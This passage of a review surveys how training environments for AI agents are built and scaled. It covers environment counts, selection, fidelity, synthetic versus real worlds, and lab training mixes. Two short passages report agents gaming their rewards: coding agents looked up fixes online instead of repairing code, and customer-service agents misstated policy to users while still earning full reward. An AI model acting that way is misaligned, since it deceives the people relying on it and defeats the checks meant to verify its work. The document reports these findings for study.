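If variants and tasks account for similar parts of the remaining loss, doubling either has a similar effect. The developer with 500 tasks should then buy more tasks, and the one with 5,000 should buy more variants. The better purchase changes from tasks to variants at about 23 tasks per variant.

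He and colleagues estimate that adding a new world gives the most improvement per dollar if it costs less than about $40, including the cost of running it. They expect a repository with working tests to cost more than that, and the replicas that laboratories buy for $20,000 cost 500 times as much. A model can write an app with its own tools and records for a few dollars, which would be good value if agents learned as much from it as from the repositories, apps and websites in their experiments. Neither study tested this directly, although the SynthAPI results suggest that such apps are valuable once a collection has thousands of tasks.

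He and colleagues also give a recipe for scaling environments, tasks, model size and attempts per task together as the computing budget *C* increases. Environments should grow as *C*^0.34, tasks as *C*^0.27, model size as *C*^0.26 and attempts per task as *C*^0.13. With 16 times the budget, a developer would use about 2.6 times as many environments, 2.1 times as many tasks, a model twice as large and 1.4 times as many attempts per task.

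The paper's derivation doesn't support these exponents. In its solution, each quantity grows as *C*^(*ξ*/(1 + *α*)) with the same *ξ*, so attempts, which have the smallest *α*, should grow fastest. A test on a 14-billion-parameter model in mathematics and coding provides better evidence. The model reached 51.3% with the recipe's 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts per task, compared with 42.9% when nearly the whole budget went to attempts and 47.3% when the data budget was divided equally. These results support shifting the budget away from repeated attempts, but they don't establish the exact proportions.

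### Choosing among existing environments

More environments can also make training worse. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 environments in which the agent must interpret images, and trained on increasing numbers of them with a fixed computing budget. Performance rose and fell instead of improving steadily.

They then selected 30 environments by the abilities each one exercises. GPT-5 broke down 40 trajectories from each environment into steps such as identifying a target's position, which produced a list of 72 core abilities. The selection adds one environment at a time, choosing the one with the highest

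gain = *λ*₁ · new coverage − *λ*₂ · redundancy − *λ*₃ · conflict

New coverage counts abilities that the selected environments lack, and redundancy is the similarity to the closest environment already selected. Conflict measures whether training on the new environment would push the model's parameters in the opposite direction from training on a selected one. The *λ* values are weights.

The table gives scores on environments not used in training. Scores for single-step tasks are success rates, and scores for longer tasks are average rewards on a common scale.

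| Training environments | 4B model, single-step | 4B model, longer | 8B model, single-step | 8B model, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 at random, balanced by category | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

The conflict check mattered most. Without it, the smaller model's score on longer tasks fell to 6.8, below the untrained model's. Conflict may be a particular problem with images. When Zhu and colleagues converted a set of environments to text, a single model trained on all of them performed only 1.3% worse than separate models trained on each, compared with 10.7% worse with images. The fixed budget also put the full pool at a disadvantage, because each of the 200 environments received less training, and the researchers accept that some may not have had enough.

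The evidence that extra environments become less useful is weaker for text-based tool use. Xu and colleagues trained on 50, 75 and 85 of EnvFactory's environments and found a smaller gain from the second increase than from the first. They attribute this to overlap, but the second increase added only 10 environments, while the first added 25. In EnvScaler, the first 20 environments brought most of the improvement.

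Developers can also improve coverage by changing the order in which a model trains on its tasks. EnvSched does this during RL with 51 of EnvScaler's environments and 2,550 tasks. It fills half of each batch with tasks from the environments used least so far, and the other half with tasks on which it predicts that attempts will receive different scores. It bases these predictions on results from similar tasks, including tasks with the same sequence of operations in another environment.

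This raised the average number of environments in a batch of 64 tasks from 36.5 to 46.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-8B averaged 48.8 on three tool-use benchmarks after 40 training steps, a higher score than random selection reached at any point in 120 steps. Yang and colleagues found that neither half of the method was enough on its own.

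## Fidelity and transfer to other systems

Thousands of varied training environments can all leave out the same features of real systems, such as slow payment services. How much this matters depends on which features are missing and what the agent has to learn.

### Six kinds of fidelity

A copy of a shop can match the real one in some respects but not others. The table applies six kinds of fidelity to Ana's cancellation, based on the environments in earlier sections.

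| Kind | In the shop | Hand-built replicas | Synthesised worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The cancel button or tool looks and works as it does in the real shop | Close when people install the real software or copy a product | Close when the pipeline has manuals or screenshots, otherwise invented |
| Rules | A delivered lamp can't be cancelled, and a cancelled kettle goes back into stock | As good as the builders' knowledge of the business | Usually the rules of a typical shop, and few of them |
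| Data | Years of orders, and customers with two accounts | Sampled from real sites in WebArena, mostly invented in τ-bench | Often a handful of records, though WildAWM builds up weeks of history |
| Users | Ana forgets her order number or changes her mind | A language model usually plays her | A language model usually plays her |
| Errors and delays | The payment service times out during the refund | Mostly missing | Mostly missing unless developers add them |
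| Difficulty | The agent fails about as often as in the real shop, and for the same reasons | Rarely measured | Rarely measured |

People have the clearest advantage on rules, provided they know the business. Barber and Denain point out that companies such as Slack and Salesforce understand their own products' unusual cases better than anyone, which makes them natural partners for laboratories. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support environment built at Uber that resembles Ana's shop. Its refund tool also updates the order's status and records the action on the customer's ticket. Another locks an account after fraud and cancels all the account's pending orders. An outsider could easily miss these side effects. The environment also includes deliberate failures and missing data, but the paper gives no results for agents trained in it.

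Developers of synthesised worlds often emphasise qualities other than fidelity. Song and colleagues compare types of environment on whether they are scalable, consistent, controllable, stable and explainable, but not on how closely they match a real system. They give programs full marks on all five criteria.

Interface fidelity includes the agent program, the software that gives the model its instructions and passes on its tool calls. EnvScaler's model improved little on one outside test, where it had to reach every tool through two general commands. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the technology company Xiaomi, describes training with many small agent programs so that the model doesn't depend on how any one of them works. Xiaomi avoided commercial agent programs in this training because they contain extra instructions that the verifiers don't score, and a model could learn to ignore those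 instructions.

Hand-built shops have no advantage in simulating customers, since a language model plays Ana in τ-bench too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues whose title describes simulated users as "unreliable proxies for human users". The choice of simulator can also change a score considerably, as it did for AutoForge's agent.

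Both kinds of environment reproduce errors and delays poorly, and agents also handle them poorly. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 tool requests and on altered versions of them. The 22 kinds of alteration come from problems reported by developers or in earlier research. Typing errors and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Tool errors, such as a timeout on the first call, reduced it by about 30%, and misleading information about similar tools reduced it by about 40%. Larger models weren't reliably better.

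The test gives full credit for repeating the correct call after an error. In a real shop, the refund might have gone through before the timeout, and a second call could refund Ana twice. A more faithful environment would require the agent to check whether the refund had gone through before trying again.

Some of this robustness can come from training on other problems. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples with altered requests and tool descriptions. This closed about 27% of the gap caused by tool errors, even though the training included no such errors. Accuracy on unaltered requests stayed about the same. Developers can also add errors deliberately. In Qwen-AgentWorld's experiments with business tools, this turned a slight loss into a gain.

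### Why a less realistic world can be more useful

To cancel a customer's order, an agent has to find the order, read its status, check the cancellation rule, cancel it and confirm the result. It can practise all of these steps in a simple simulated shop with invented products, as long as the tools work and the rule applies there.

*PhantomEnvironments* tests how far training can transfer from a very artificial world that contains no real facts. Its fictional people are linked by family and friendship, and a program uses templates to write an article about each person. The agent searches these articles to answer questions such as "Who is the sister of a friend of Alice's parent?" Questions can chain together up to seven of these relationships, and a logic program computes the correct answers.

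The researchers trained four small models this way with RL and no teacher, then tested them on questions about real Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score, which measures the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, an established test, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, a harder one. Both Qwen models also learned to search more often when a question had more links, a habit that doesn't depend on the facts in the articles.

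Adding complexity didn't always help. In one version, the questions also described people by details such as a hobby. Agents learned to paste the whole question into a single search, because a rare detail led straight to the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps, so they did worse on real questions.

Real material can also let an agent take shortcuts, such as answering familiar Wikipedia questions from memory. One study measured this with pairs of questions that had the same structure, one about real things and one about invented ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8 points higher on the real versions. The gap grew to 11 points after training on real questions and closed after training in the fictional worlds.

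Xiaomi found a similar problem in coding tasks. Programmers normally have internet access, so giving it to an agent is realistic. But one agent, asked to repair the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the fix in it. Others downloaded the repaired file or looked up the original discussion. Xiaomi therefore cut the containers off from the network and deleted the later project history. It then had another agent search for remaining leaks, and repeated the clean-up until that agent found none. In the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. Making the environment less realistic made the model more likely to practise repairing code instead of looking up the fix.

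An environment can look convincing and still not work. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". To vibe code is to let a language model write software with little checking. The complaint applies to both hand-built and automatically synthesised environments, because contractors who build replicas can use the same coding models as an automatic pipeline.

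*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft deals with such faults. People first record themselves using a website. A coding agent studies the recordings and writes a replica with its own database and invented data. The first version usually has dead buttons and actions that leave the data inconsistent, so people review it and the agent corrects it, typically over three to five rounds. The replicas are therefore between hand-built and synthesised environments. The repairs are worthwhile, since Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that missing buttons harmed training much more than placeholder text did.

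### DeepSeek-V3.2's training mix

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives an unusually clear account of the agent tasks behind a production model:

| Domain | Tasks | Environment | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search services | Synthesised |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real code repositories | Extracted from GitHub |
| Problem-solving with code | 5,908 | Real programming notebooks | Extracted from existing sources |
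| General agent tasks | 4,417 | 1,827 synthesised environments | Synthesised |

About 95% of the tasks used real environments. But DeepSeek synthesised the search questions as well as the general tasks, so only 36% of the total combined a real environment with an existing task.

For DeepSeek's general tasks, an agent starts with a category such as trip planning, collects data from the internet and stores it in a database. It then writes the tools, a simple task, a solution and a verifier, and makes the task harder in steps. The solution has to get its information through the tools, whereas SynthAPI's solver can read the whole database, so DeepSeek's solution is better evidence that an agent could complete the task. DeepSeek also discarded any task that its model never solved in 100 attempts.

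One of these tasks asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The price of the second night's hotel determines how much the traveller can spend on meals and sightseeing. A valid plan is hard to find but easy to check. On a sample of 50 general tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%. The tasks are difficult for different reasons than customer service, where an agent may struggle to find out what the customer wants or whether the policy allows it.

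DeepSeek also trained V3.2 after supervised fine-tuning with RL on the synthesised general tasks alone. The model improved substantially on τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. RL in only the real code and search environments had not improved an earlier model, V3.2-Exp, on these three benchmarks.

This is good evidence that synthesised business tools can fill a gap that real coding environments leave, but not that synthesised environments are better than real ones of the same kind. DeepSeek didn't equalise the number of tasks or the computing power, and it shows the gains only in a chart. The three tests also resemble the general tasks more than they resemble code repair. A hand-built collection of business tools might have worked just as well.

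### Laboratory mixes in 2026

Later reports describe similar combinations. In MiMo-V2.6's RL training, 68% of the tasks were coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% long-context tasks. The coding tasks came from GitHub, Xiaomi's own employees, public collections and commercial suppliers. Agents wrote additional coding tasks from existing code.

For general tool use, Xiaomi's agents built thousands of environments from real files and imitations of software. The imitations copy the software's operations, data changes, output formats and error messages. They run locally, so they avoid network delays and usage limits. This makes training easier to repeat but less like real use. The verifiers also check for unwanted changes to unrelated records.

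The cybersecurity tasks are closer to real work. Each asks the agent to trigger a known fault in an existing program. Unlike those in the CyberGym benchmark, Xiaomi's tasks include the compiled program as well as its source code, so the agent can run the program and watch what happens, as a security researcher would.

| Report | Real software, websites or material | Synthesised environments |
|---|---|---|
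| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 95% of agent tasks | 5% of agent tasks |
| *GLM-5* (2026) | Over 10,000 environments from software issues in nine languages, and search questions based on two million web pages | Thousands of command-line environments |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Code repositories and known security faults | Thousands of general environments with imitated software |
| *IQuest-Q1* (2026) | GitHub repositories and industrial data | Environments covering a wide range of occupations |
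| *Fara-1.5* | Attempts on live websites, 60% of training examples | Attempts in six replicas, 12.8% of training examples |

These developers mostly use real software when it is public and safe to run, and synthesise environments for private systems or actions that can't be undone. Their mixes of real and synthesised environments show what laboratories find practical, but may not be the best proportions. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model and raised its score on DeepSWE, a coding test, from 58.4 to 72.6, but the increase doesn't show how much each kind of environment contributed.

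### Controlled comparisons

A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one in a hand-built shop environment and one in a synthesised one, with the same number of tasks, the same computing power and no teacher. Both copies would then work in a third shop that neither had seen.

*PhantomEnvironments* comes close to this design, although it covers search questions rather than tools that change records. It compared training on about 55,000 questions from fictional worlds with training on 55,000 from two human-curated collections about Wikipedia. It used the same RL method and search system for both, trained on each question once, and repeated every run with a second random seed.

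On three tests that used the same version of Wikipedia as the human-curated questions, all four models scored higher after training on real data than after training in the fictional worlds. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 30.8 before training, 52.2 after training in the fictional worlds and 56.7 after training on real data, so the gain from the fictional worlds was about 83% of the gain from real data. On three newer tests, the advantage of real data shrank for every model and disappeared for the two Qwen models. Real data seems to help most when the test covers the same facts as the training data.

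*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training Llama-3.1-8B on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic problems came from four environments, each with a different type of exercise. The model trained on them did better on two mathematics tests and was more likely to solve new programming problems within ten tries. This may be due more to the variety of the synthetic problems than to their being synthetic, because the real problems were all of one type. None of the problems involve an agent working in a changing world.

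Other comparisons are less favourable to synthesis, including the one between SWE-Gym's real tasks and SWE-smith's planted faults, and the lower value that He and colleagues assign to synthetic data.

Experiments with equal numbers of environments from each source are feasible. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four ways of synthesising command-line tasks, using 100 verified environments from each and the same RL method. A fifth group of 100 hand-built environments would have allowed a direct comparison between hand-built and synthesised environments.

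### Tests on live websites

Awadallah and colleagues tested whether training on replicas of websites transfers to the real sites. They built replicas of four sites and had an agent based on GPT-5.4 attempt tasks in them. They then fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the successful attempts and tested it on the live sites. The baseline was the same model, trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites.

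| Live website | Baseline | With replica training |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The model improved on all four sites, although the live versions had advertisements, delays and different layouts. The replicas were evidently close enough to be useful, but the trained model had also seen more data than the baseline, and all of the extra data trained it to imitate GPT-5.4. A third model, trained on the same amount of extra data from replicas of unrelated sites, would show whether copying these particular sites mattered.

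Live tests like this also leave out irreversible actions, which most need a replica. When the agent asks for permission, an automatic reply tells it to continue without taking any irreversible step, so Ana's cancellation could be tested only in a replica.

Replicas also make it easier to score attempts accurately. On live sites, Awadallah and colleagues use language models to judge attempts from screenshots and the agent's actions. In replicas, a judge can use the exact changes to the database records, and it makes fewer mistakes. The team therefore prefers a replica whenever it can support the task.

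### Failed transfer

Training in a simplified environment can lower a model's performance elsewhere, as it did for one of Simia's models on AppWorld and for AgentScaler's model on VitaBench.

Training in real environments doesn't guarantee transfer either. V3.2-Exp's RL in real code and search environments didn't help it with business tools. Microsoft's earlier Fara-7B, which had trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of new tasks in the six Fara-1.5 replicas, which include email and calendars. The newer 9-billion-parameter model, which had trained in those replicas, completed 71.8%. It also started from a better base model, so the replicas don't account for the whole difference. Still, training on public web pages seems to prepare a model poorly for tasks like changing someone's calendar.

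### Simplified tests and stronger teachers

Most of the gains in earlier sections were measured on hand-built tests such as τ²-Bench, BFCL and AppWorld. These tests are independent of the training environments but share many of their simplifications. For example, a synthesised shop and τ-bench's shop both have tidy records and reliable tools, so the score of an agent trained in the first and tested in the second is weak evidence of how it would handle a refund that times out.

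An agent can also score well on a test while giving the customer wrong information. When Arora and colleagues' system rewarded only the outcome, agents misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. For example, an agent could cancel the kettle correctly but tell Ana that a refund to another card was impossible, even though the policy allowed it. A verifier that checks only the database would still give that attempt full reward.

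Many experiments, including EnvScaler's and Fara-1.5's, also train a student to imitate a stronger teacher model working in the new environment, so much of the student's skill may come from the teacher. SimSAT's results support this, because its student improved greatly on AppWorld even when the simulator couldn't see any earlier calls.

EnvScaler, Agent World Model and *PhantomEnvironments* all report gains from RL alone, so learning from teacher models can't account for all of the improvement. DeepSeek's model had already been through SFT, but its further improvement came from RL on synthesised tasks.

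Agents may learn only the details of their training worlds, so researchers also test them in dissimilar domains. Training in the EnvScaler environments least similar to the test domain helped almost as much as training in the most similar ones, and training on fictional family trees improved agents' search on Wikipedia. Both results suggest that agents learn general habits, such as looking up a record before acting on it.

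These replies are more convincing about teachers than about simplified tests, since most experiments that use only RL also rely on simulated benchmarks. Awadallah and colleagues used live websites but also relied on a teacher. WildAWM comes closer to avoiding both problems, because RL alone raised its larger model's average on a set of outside tests, one of which uses live websites. The average doesn't show how much the model improved on that test.
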